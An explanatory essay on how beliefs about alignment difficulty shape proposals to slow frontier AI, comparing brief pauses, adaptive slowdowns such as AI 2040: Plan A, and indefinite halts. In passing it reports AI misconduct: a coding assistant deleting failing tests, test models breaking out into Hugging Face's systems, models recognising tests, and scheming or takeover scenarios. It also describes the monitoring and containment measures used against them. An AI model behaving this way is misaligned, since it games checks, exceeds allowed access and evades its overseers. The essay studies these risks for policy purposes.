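# How beliefs about alignment difficulty shape how fast people want AI to advance

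## The three positions and the beliefs behind them

Proposals to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) differ greatly in how long the delay would last, even among people who all fear that companies will build AI systems more capable than any human and then lose control of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but he opposes a stop. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work) until 2040. One of its members told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development that might otherwise take a single year should take "maybe a decade or so". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in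 2025, want work on the most capable systems to halt with no date for a restart.

Losing control means that people can no longer stop or correct the AI systems they have built. Nobody has settled exactly when control counts as lost. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), mentions early markers, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's data centre, and late ones, such as a billion deaths. It leans towards the early markers because governments may have lost the power to intervene by the time a late one arrives. People also want to slow AI to prevent misuse, soften job losses or keep power from concentrating, and those reasons could justify a delay even if control were easy to keep.

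### The basic terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A coding assistant is misaligned in a small way if its user wants a working program and it deletes the failing tests instead. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If AI systems match a company's scientists in January and far surpass every scientist by December, takeoff has lasted less than a year.

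*Pace* is how fast the most capable AI systems advance over calendar time. A law that made companies wait 90 days before using a new model to build its successor would lower the pace without taking away anyone's access to chatbots. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, stresses this distinction because many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone unplugging ChatGPT. She points out that companies could stop building more powerful systems tomorrow and people could keep using today's.

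A developer's *lead* is the time a rival would need to reach its present capability. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers now learn a lot from American models and algorithms. *Overhang* means unused chips, data or methods that allow a sudden jump in capability when a pause ends. If factories keep making AI chips through a five-year ban on large training runs, the first company to train a model afterwards can use five years of extra chips at once.

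### The positions side by side

| Position | Length of delay | Capability level at which it starts | What ends it | A present holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief buffer | Months to about two years | Near human-level AI | Safety work catches up, or rivals come too close | Dario Amodei |
| Adaptive slowdown | Years, perhaps a decade or more | Roughly when AI can fully automate software engineering | No fixed date; development speeds up as the evidence of risk weakens | AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040: Plan A* |
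| Indefinite halt | No stated end | Today's level | A safety condition, however long it takes to meet | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares |

Real people fit these rows imperfectly. Amodei's placement is based on the modest size of the delays he proposes, since he rejects the word "pause" altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

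People in the middle row also disagree with each other about when slowing should start. The AI Futures Project ties the start to a milestone it calls Automated Coder, at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members are confident that aggressive slowing is right from roughly that point, but they disagree about whether to start today, partly because their median forecasts for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

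Advocates of a halt differ on the conditions for lifting it. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered the statement. The prohibition is narrower than a halt to all frontier development (work on the most capable systems), because companies could keep improving AI that falls short of superintelligence.

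### Three estimates

Alignment difficulty is the amount and kind of work people must do before anyone can build very capable AI with a low risk of losing control of it. The kind matters as much as the amount. If the remaining work is mostly careful engineering, such as better training, better monitoring and a willingness to hold back a bad model, a company can do much of it while building the AI. Amodei thinks something like this, and writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If the work instead depends on a scientific understanding that nobody has yet, careful engineering will not produce that understanding, and no one can say in advance how long the science will take.

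Soares, in remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance above 90%. This is his own description and isn't based on a survey, but few people in the debate would deny that the gap is large. Good behaviour in testing cannot yet resolve the disagreement. Rodriguez reports that safety testers found OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

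A hypothesis follows from this estimate: the harder people think alignment is, the longer the delay they want. Amodei's stated view fits this well. He believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. By his own account, then, if he thought alignment was hard enough, he would move from the top row of the table towards the bottom one.

But two other estimates can override the hypothesis. One is how much of the alignment work AI systems can do. *Automated alignment research* is alignment research done mostly or wholly by AI systems. To use invented numbers, if alignment requires 1,000 researcher-years of work and 100 people are available, they need ten years. If AI makes each of them ten times as productive, they need one. A person who expects this can think alignment is very hard and still ask for only a short delay, provided it comes when AI is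 good enough to help but not yet good enough to take over. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project values time late in takeoff more than time early in it. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, but changed position after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best researchers on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The commenter now thinks another six months might decide the outcome.

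A thousand AI-written alignment results are little use if some are subtly wrong and no human can find out which. At some stage people may have to accept a *handoff*, the point at which they entrust further safety work to AI systems they can no longer fully check. People who think a safe handoff is close will want only enough time to reach it, while those who doubt that the AI doing the work can be trusted may want a delay long enough for humans to solve alignment without its help.

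The remaining estimate is *durability*, meaning how long a slowdown holds before someone breaks, repeals or abandons it. The AI Futures Project recommends slowdowns of very different lengths depending on who takes part. It thinks slowing American companies alone can gain a year or so before China catches up, whereas an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. In one of its examples, which uses numbers it describes as highly uncertain, a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Good American regulation, loose enough to keep the country ahead of China, lowers that to about 40%. The United States then accepts the remaining risk, though the danger alone would justify slowing down further, because more delay would give up its lead.

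A slowdown that collapses can also leave people worse off than a shorter one that ends on purpose. The AI Futures Project calls the idle computing power that could build up under an international agreement "dry tinder", because it could drive a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves. Someone who expects a long halt to end that way might prefer a brief buffer, however hard they think alignment is. But someone who thinks alignment is only moderately hard might accept a long slowdown if a treaty looks likely to last, since the extra years would add safety without letting a less careful developer take the lead.

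### How the question became practical in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the leading AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's early account, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026), the models were focused on solving the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions.

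The US government had meanwhile begun to affect releases. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. Those measures governed who could use finished models but not how fast companies developed the next ones. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described companies deciding how fast to develop models as facing a prisoner's dilemma: all might be safer if all slowed, but a company that slows alone loses ground.

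On 28 July employees of the companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down first. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

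A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved that day has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. The signers were still a small and self-selected part of the workforce. Mowshowitz quotes a tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

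The signers named no length of delay. They also left out the capability level at which one should begin and the condition that should end it, which are the very columns that separate the three positions. The personal comments on the letter show how much room this left:

- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace dangerous yet, and wanted the option to slow down in case it became so.
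- David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want "an internationally coordinated slowdown, or an indefinite ban on AI development".
- Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one.

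Mowshowitz defends the letter's vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign. Soares judged the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but "softpedaling", in part because a phrase like "emerging risks" can cover anything from a hacking incident to the end of humanity. The comments fit both readings. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies want there to be a way to slow AI down, but almost no evidence of how long they would use it.

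There is also some dispute about whether the tools to slow AI development already exist. The signers wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace the whole frontier. A week later, the AI Futures Project argued that the US government could already slow American companies with little setup time, for example by requiring them to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none to train new models. Both claims could be true, since a rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones, but the difference matters to anyone who wants only a short delay.

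More specific proposals followed in the autumn. Amodei called for slower progress in September, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and published his outline for legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams's *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies may use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) reports that OpenAI published figures on how its base models' perplexity (how poorly a model predicts text) had changed over time, and suggested using perplexity to track progress and help set the pace. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to Amodei's outline the night it was published by pointing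 to a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

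## The case for a brief pause near human-level AI

People who favour a brief pause want the most careful developer to keep advancing until its AI systems can do most research, including most safety research. The developer would then stop making its systems more capable and use its lead over rivals to work on safety before continuing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Supporters want the pause to come late so that researchers can study the systems that worry them and put many copies of those systems to work on the problem.

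Some supporters regard such a pause as second best. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) prefers a global pause lasting decades, but he wants companies to be ready in case nobody can arrange one. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would then pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasted. They would use AI just short of superintelligence to do alignment research. Just before the rival caught up, they would release a superintelligence they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race continues. He is arguing against the view that a company must stop at once whatever its rivals do, which he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness".

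### Burning a lead

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes "burning a lead" as a form of restraint that one developer can practise alone. The developer gets far enough ahead that it can slow down and spend the time on safety without falling behind. For example, a company nine months ahead could spend six months on safety and resume still three months ahead. If it spent twelve months, it would fall behind, which Carlsmith calls dropping out of the race.

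The plan works even if rivals keep going at full speed, so the company doesn't have to negotiate an agreement with them or inspect anyone's data centres. Burning a lead also avoids much of the danger Carlsmith sees in collective slowdowns, that whoever enforces them may end up with a great deal of power over AI. In Alexander's version, several companies pause together, so they need a deal with each other but not with the rivals behind them.

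The drawback is that the company has only as much time as its lead gives it. Carlsmith points out that this may not be much if everyone is racing, even if they are racing to gain a lead they can use up later. A developer that wants time for safety later therefore has a reason to hurry now, and so does every competitor with the same plan.

### A roadmap for a company with only a lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is mainly a plan for an international slowdown, but one of its supplements, the Alignment Roadmap, covers a world without one. Two of the scenario's authors, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, developed the roadmap's ideas. They assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its competitors and will give up several months of that for safety. They describe the roadmap as rough research notes, and expect that what companies really do will be much less reasonable.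 It has four phases:

1. **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the labour of AI research roughly three times as productive. Until then, AI systems are too weak to pose major existential risks directly, and also too weak to transform safety research.
2. **Mitigation and elicitation** runs from that point to the start of the pause. AI systems are now capable enough for *scheming* to be a serious worry, meaning that a system pretends to be aligned while working against its developers. They are also very useful, so the company tries to get good safety work out of them while limiting the damage a schemer could do.
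3. **The pause** begins when AI reaches a capability level called Min-H and ends at the handoff. It uses up most of the lead.
4. **Post-handoff** is the period in which AI systems manage further development, including the alignment of their own successors.

Minimum-handoff AI (Min-H) is a system whose general abilities would be enough for a workable handoff if it were also sufficiently aligned and its developers had filled any narrow gaps in its skills. It must at least be able to automate both AI research and continuing technical safety work. The definition covers only ability, so a Min-H system could be scheming. The company pauses to turn such a system into one that people can trust with the work.

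Greenblatt and Larsen favour waiting until Min-H mainly because AI helps more as it improves. In one estimate, Greenblatt assumes that the speed-up in safety research equals the speed-up in AI research raised to the power of 0.6. Safety research gains less because its problems are less clear and its results are harder to check. Under this formula, when AI makes AI research 3 times as fast, it makes safety research about 1.9 times as fast, so a three-month pause yields about six months of ordinary safety research. When AI research is 15 times as fast, safety research is about 5.1 times as fast, and the same pause yields about fifteen months. The exponent is a guess, but saving the lead for later is better under any formula in which AI's help keeps growing.

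The argument also works only if reaching Min-H is fairly safe compared with going beyond it, an assumption the roadmap leaves unstated. This safety depends on *control*, the measures that keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. If control fails before the company reaches Min-H, the company may never get to use the time it saved.

Going past Min-H before pausing would add risk without producing much more usable research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to be the bottleneck by then, since people would have to hold a smarter system back until they had checked its work. They would go further only in special cases, such as when the developer is confident it has a method that will prevent scheming in more capable systems too.

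They also allow for slowing down earlier. A company with a large lead could pause before Min-H and still have enough time left when it got there, though they think a lead that large is unlikely in the world they describe. Poor security is another reason to slow down early, because if Chinese developers advance mainly by using leaked American models and methods, an American slowdown also slows China and gives up little of the lead.

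The remaining exception is when the developer would lose the ability to control smarter systems before Min-H. It would be natural to pause just before that point, which may come before Min-H, but Greenblatt and Larsen would not always do so. They think the total risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some chance of losing control at the earlier stages and keeps more time for making the handoff safe. Their view depends on the handoff being the more dangerous step, and someone with less faith in control would pause earlier.

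Researchers spend most of the pause finding out whether the AI's good behaviour in tests is real. Because a scheming AI could fake it, they build AI systems with known faults, test ways to detect and remove those faults, and hope that the methods also work on the real system. Once they have reason to think the system isn't scheming, they can test it on the hard-to-check work it would do after the handoff, and train it further where it does badly.

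The company should not use up its whole lead this way, because the AI systems that take over the work will need some of it to proceed carefully. If alignment turns out to require few resources, these systems can share the method with rivals. If it requires many, rivals who are racing hard won't use it, and the AI systems will have to outpace them or find some way to stop them. Greenblatt and Larsen say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even for a company that follows the plan.

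### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei is more hopeful about what a short delay can do, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used that time to advance alignment.

He did not support a pause in 2023, when the idea first drew wide attention, because he could not see what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He writes that studying alignment on them felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers build it badly. Greenblatt and Larsen make the same argument about future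 models.

Two developments persuaded Amodei that the time had come. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a group of similarly misaligned but more capable AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

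The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* list the same four uses that Amodei's essay gives for the extra time: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and the testing and evaluation of models. Companies already work on all four. Amodei is asking for time to do more of this work and do it better, and does not say that anyone must first make a scientific breakthrough.

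Amodei's request differs from a single pause because training never has to stop. Companies would take the time to align and safeguard each model, outside evaluators working inside the companies would confirm that they had, and the many small delays would add up to an extra year or two. His plan also differs from using up a lead over competitors, because he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits so that none loses its commercial position by slowing down. He admits that some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. The plan does depend on a lead over China, which The Indian Express reports he wants to protect with chip export restrictions and stronger defences against model theft.

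The measures he has proposed so far may fall well short of a year. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a model of AI progress that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project use:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
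| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. They assume that the longer waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, and that developers keep to the shorter one throughout takeoff. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to training its next model postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If automating white-collar work is roughly what Amodei means by a critical level of capability, the 60-to-90-day rule would provide less than half of the shortest delay he hopes for. However, Amodei wants a government agency to be able to lengthen the waiting period substantially.

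### What the position assumes

Amodei's version assumes that alignment is moderately difficult, so that a year or two of careful work makes a large difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this "The Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Alexander's case, like Greenblatt and Larsen's, doesn't depend on moderate difficulty in the same way. They recommend burning the lead as the best use of limited time, whether or not that time is enough.

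All versions assume a lot of help from AI, but AI systems might become excellent at programming long before they are any good at the conceptual side of safety research. Min-H would then arrive late, and AI might already be speeding up AI research enormously when the pause began. The company would be starting its safety work with much more dangerous systems than it had planned for.

The third assumption, short durability, is that no slowdown will last much longer than the lead that makes it possible. It may be even shorter, because a company has to be willing to give up its lead. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article, describes a show of hands that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo took among about 100 people, some 40% of them from frontier AI companies. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research,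 and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that it would have a three-month lead and give up one month of it. The poll was informal and showed only what one audience expected, but even if safety research ran five times as fast, one month would yield only five months' worth.

### When the time runs out

A company's lead lasts only until its rivals catch up, whether or not anyone has solved alignment by then. Researchers might discover in the last week that their best system is still deceiving them, and the company would have to hand over to it anyway or fall behind. Lifland thinks this sort of failure is likely. He thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, and that even with AI speeding up the work, researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

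Alexander replies that a company should compare a short pause with the alternatives actually available to it. If the race cannot be stopped, the company has only two or six months, which it can use well or badly. Carlsmith likewise thinks limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference.

Even if a pause fails to solve alignment, it might produce evidence that makes other options possible. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that a company that catches its AI systems scheming should use the evidence to push for an international agreement, though they warn that governments may remain unconvinced. The company could also stop, let a competitor overtake it, and then offer its safety methods to whoever takes the lead, but they doubt that many chief executives would allow this.

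Lifland accepts part of the reply. If China seems determined to race regardless, he too would want the United States to continue as slowly as it can without losing its lead. But he would first pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, whereas Amodei rejects a pause.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether the rival will rush regardless. Carlsmith imagines a race between two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if the other does, it is 60%. If the rival is certain to rush, you have a strong argument for finishing first and can pause only briefly at most. But if neither country rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, so being the only one to rush would add 40 percentage points of risk. Carlsmith warns that pessimism about the rival can be self-fulfilling, since a country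 that expects the other to rush will rush too, which gives the other a reason to rush.

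## The case for a slowdown that adjusts to the evidence

Supporters of an adaptive slowdown want its length to depend on how the safety work is going, whereas a brief pause gives researchers only as much time as a lead over competitors allows, which may not be enough. They think it is a mistake to fix the length in advance, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They want developers to go slowly while the risk looks high, speed up when they have good evidence that the next step is safe, and stop if something goes wrong.

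Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040*, calls the amount of time alignment needs a "big unknown" in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He thinks a few months or even a year is probably too short, because he expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps to restart a training run with a different design. He doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, would need only a few years. The right delay could therefore vary severalfold, depending on facts that nobody will know until the work is under way.

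Carlsmith suggests deciding how long a slowdown should last by comparing the benefits and harms of each extra year. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks each year of delay could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades. On this view, the case for waiting depends on how fast the risk is falling. Carlsmith therefore disagrees with people who would keep development stopped until someone produces a formal proof of safety or nearly every expert agrees.

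### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an adaptive slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, and the group stresses that it is not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not one of its official authors, explains the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the plan, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it cannot slow its companies without letting China catch up, so it proposes that the two countries regulate AI together. China accepts partly because it is losing the race and would welcome a tie. Since neither side trusts the other, the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The two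 countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and put them in licensed data centres that the other country's inspectors can enter. Plan A estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips.

Progress then goes through several stages:

- **2029:** Large-scale AI research stops for about six months.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies train new models again, under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same rate. Anyone in the world can use the resulting models.
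- **Mid-2030s:** Development stops at roughly the level of the best human experts. Huge numbers of AI systems at this level work on alignment, among many other problems.
- **About 2040:** Once people are very confident that these systems are aligned, they hand some powers over to them, including control of nuclear weapons. The AI systems then develop superintelligence.

The long stop in the mid-2030s relies on controlling the AI systems that do the alignment research, because they might not be aligned themselves. They run in guarded data centres whose outgoing connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything they do and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander doesn't think these measures would contain a superintelligence, so the plan stops before building one.

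Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan lets the stop continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, so the year in the title is not a deadline. Alexander says the AI systems in the story move on soon after the 2040 handover only for the sake of the narrative, and that people should give them until 2100 if they need that long to be sure.

But the authors see risks in going too slowly before the handover. The agreement might fall apart. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might reach superintelligence, though they estimate this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a few hidden supercomputers are enough to train a dangerous system, inspectors can't be sure of finding them. The authors therefore want to finish the work within a decade or two.

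This slowdown would not feel slow to people living through it. In the story, the economy roughly doubles every year by the mid-2030s, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%, but he prefers the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

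### Four ways to slow American companies

Plan A starts with an international agreement, but a month after the plan came out, the AI Futures Project proposed four measures the US government could take on its own. The project suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards those that would work better but take more preparation. Companies would follow the compute shares or the nine-month lag, but not both.

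1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. They might have to spend all their computing power on customers.
2. **Minimum compute shares.** Companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. They must publish the safety work, so a company that used it as cover for capability research would be giving its results to competitors. The government measures how fast AI is improving and adjusts the shares.
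3. **A nine-month lag.** Companies may only use a model for AI research if they finished training it at least nine months earlier. Amodei's proposed waiting period works in a similar way, but is at most a third as long.
4. **A cap on assessed risk.** Independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate how likely each company is to cause a catastrophe over a coming period. The company must keep that estimate below a limit, such as 1% a month.

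The lag is attractive partly because it slows progress most when AI is speeding up research a lot. People who doubt that this will happen can accept the rule because they expect it to slow progress only a little. The lag also delays the point at which a misaligned model is capable enough to sabotage research or make its successor loyal to itself.

But the paper argues that a well-run risk cap would be better than either the shares or the lag. A constant compute share adds most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak. To use invented numbers, suppose the early part of takeoff would take twelve months and the late part two. A rule that made everything take three times as long would add 24 months to the early part and only four to the late part. Extra time is worth more in the late part, because AI is by then more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

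A cap also rewards companies for reducing risk in ways other than slowing down. If a company catches a model trying to make the next model loyal to itself, the company should stop using it until good protections are in place, rather than keep working with it more slowly. Under a cap, stopping lowers the company's assessed risk, as does choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much computing power. If a company has strong evidence that its next step is safe, it can move faster.

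### What a 1% monthly limit means

In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation cuts the risk of AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The example assumes that at full speed it takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. With three leading companies, the project calculates, a 40% risk averages roughly 1% per company per month.

Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk of takeover, the chance of avoiding takeover in all of them is 0.99^54, or about 58%. That leaves a risk of about 42%, close to the paper's figure. By the same method, a 75% risk at full speed means about 2.5% per company per month, so the cap would require companies to cut their monthly risk by about 60%.

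However, 18 months is how long takeoff lasts at full speed, and a cap would probably make it longer. If the monthly risk stays the same, every extra month adds to the total:

| Length of takeoff | Total risk at 1% per company per month | Monthly limit needed to keep the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 0.94% |
| 30 months | 60% | 0.57% |
| 10 years | 97% | 0.14% |

If the United States used up its lead of about a year over China, takeoff would last about 30 months. To keep the total risk at 40%, the monthly risk limit would then have to average not much more than half the suggested level. A slower takeoff is safer only if the monthly risk falls enough to make up for the extra months. The calculation also treats the companies' risks as independent. If their systems would all fail together or not at all, the total risk over 18 months would be only about 17%.

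The argument for a cap still holds, since the authors offer the figures as an illustration and expect regulators to adjust the limit. But this shows that regulators need a target for the whole of takeoff as well as for each month. The authors call a 1% monthly limit enormously high and compare it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

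### Building the brakes and setting thresholds

You can support an adaptive slowdown without thinking it should start today. Carlsmith wants governments and companies to start "building the brakes", so that they can slow down if they get stronger evidence that they need to. He also thinks it is misleading to imagine one pause during which researchers solve alignment. He would prefer something like a *responsible scaling policy*, which would require developers to meet safety standards at each level of capability before moving to the next. The standards could change with circumstances. For instance, regulators might accept more risk in approved projects if unapproved ones were catching up.

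The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is warier of slowing down. It stresses what people would lose if better AI arrived later, such as economic growth and new medicines. Its proposal is "if-then". Experts would first identify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power away from that research. Some would go to serving customers and building new applications, and the rest to making AI safer or helping society withstand its effects.

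IFP does not think present evidence justifies doing this yet. It wants a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to write guidelines now so that officials don't have to improvise in a crisis. It points out that the evidence is mixed on whether AI is already speeding up its own development, since Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models are improving on a faster trend, while independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Agreeing on thresholds in advance could help people with different views on this to compromise, because those who expect no great acceleration also expect that companies will never cross the thresholds.

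If a slowdown starts only at a threshold, companies may cross that threshold before anyone responds. IFP itself says that capabilities could accelerate quickly and with little warning. The AI Futures Project worries that by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached Automated Coder, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Partly for this reason, it wants companies to try a mild version of its rules now, such as spending 5–20% of their computing power on published safety research. The trial would do some good in itself, and regulators would learn how to enforce a stricter rule later.

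### Whether anyone can measure the risk

A risk cap depends on accurate risk estimates. The AI Futures Project admits that companies will try to persuade assessors that their AI is safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can withstand this pressure. A government could also use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares are harder to abuse because every company has to meet the same number, and an official who ignores a violation is easier to catch. Replacing a simple compute rule with a bad risk cap could make the public less safe.

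Even honest assessors would struggle to estimate the risk. A recent risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, contains none of the numerical estimates that a cap would require. No one can check a 1% estimate of the chance of an AI takeover against past cases, because there haven't been any. The systems being assessed may also be scheming, and Kokotajlo warns that developers could find this out only after it was too late.

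The AI Futures Project has partial answers. It would average several assessors' estimates, and use simpler rules until those estimates were ready. Plan A would also require companies to publish nearly all their AI research. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the scenario's supplements, argues that governments would otherwise depend on technical advice from employees of the companies they regulate. If the research is public, academics and rival companies can look for mistakes in a *safety case*, a developer's argument that its system is safe enough. The plan describes bad decisions by governments and companies as the most worrying way for Plan A to fail. Publication would expose a weak argument, but someone in power would still have to act on the criticism.

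### Slowing down or stopping

Some people who think AI is advancing too fast would rather pause it than slow it. But a pause requires deciding when to start and how to tell when it is safe to resume. A slowdown seems to avoid both problems. If regulators required a typical year's progress to take five years, they could start right away and would never need to choose a date for resuming.

But a slowdown requires choosing a rate, and knowing whether progress should be five or 50 times slower is no easier than knowing how long a pause should last. A regulator who can't tell whether it is safe to restart development also doesn't know whether it is safe to continue slowly. A complete stop is also a simpler rule to write and enforce, which is why the AI Futures Project puts a pause first among its domestic options. Carlsmith also accepts that anything more complicated than a stop might be too hard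 to manage at first.

An adaptive slowdown lets regulators correct the pace if they set it wrong, provided they notice the warning signs before people lose control of AI. It also lets researchers study somewhat more capable systems during the slowdown. Carlsmith thinks this matters because he expects a ban to be difficult to keep up for several decades, so researchers have to produce usable safety research before the ban fails.

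In practice the two approaches overlap a lot. Plan A includes a six-month stop and a much longer one in the mid-2030s, and raising a capability limit in steps amounts to a series of pauses. They still differ on what should happen when the evidence is unclear. A halt requires companies to wait until someone shows that it is safe to continue, while a risk cap lets them continue as long as assessors put the danger below a limit, which may still be high.

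### Research on better algorithms

Governments can count chips and inspect data centres, but ideas are much harder to control. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argued that if researchers can still share their work freely, one may publish a learning algorithm so efficient that people could build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Limits on large data centres would then be of little use. The commenter wanted governments to restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances and make spreading the results a serious crime.

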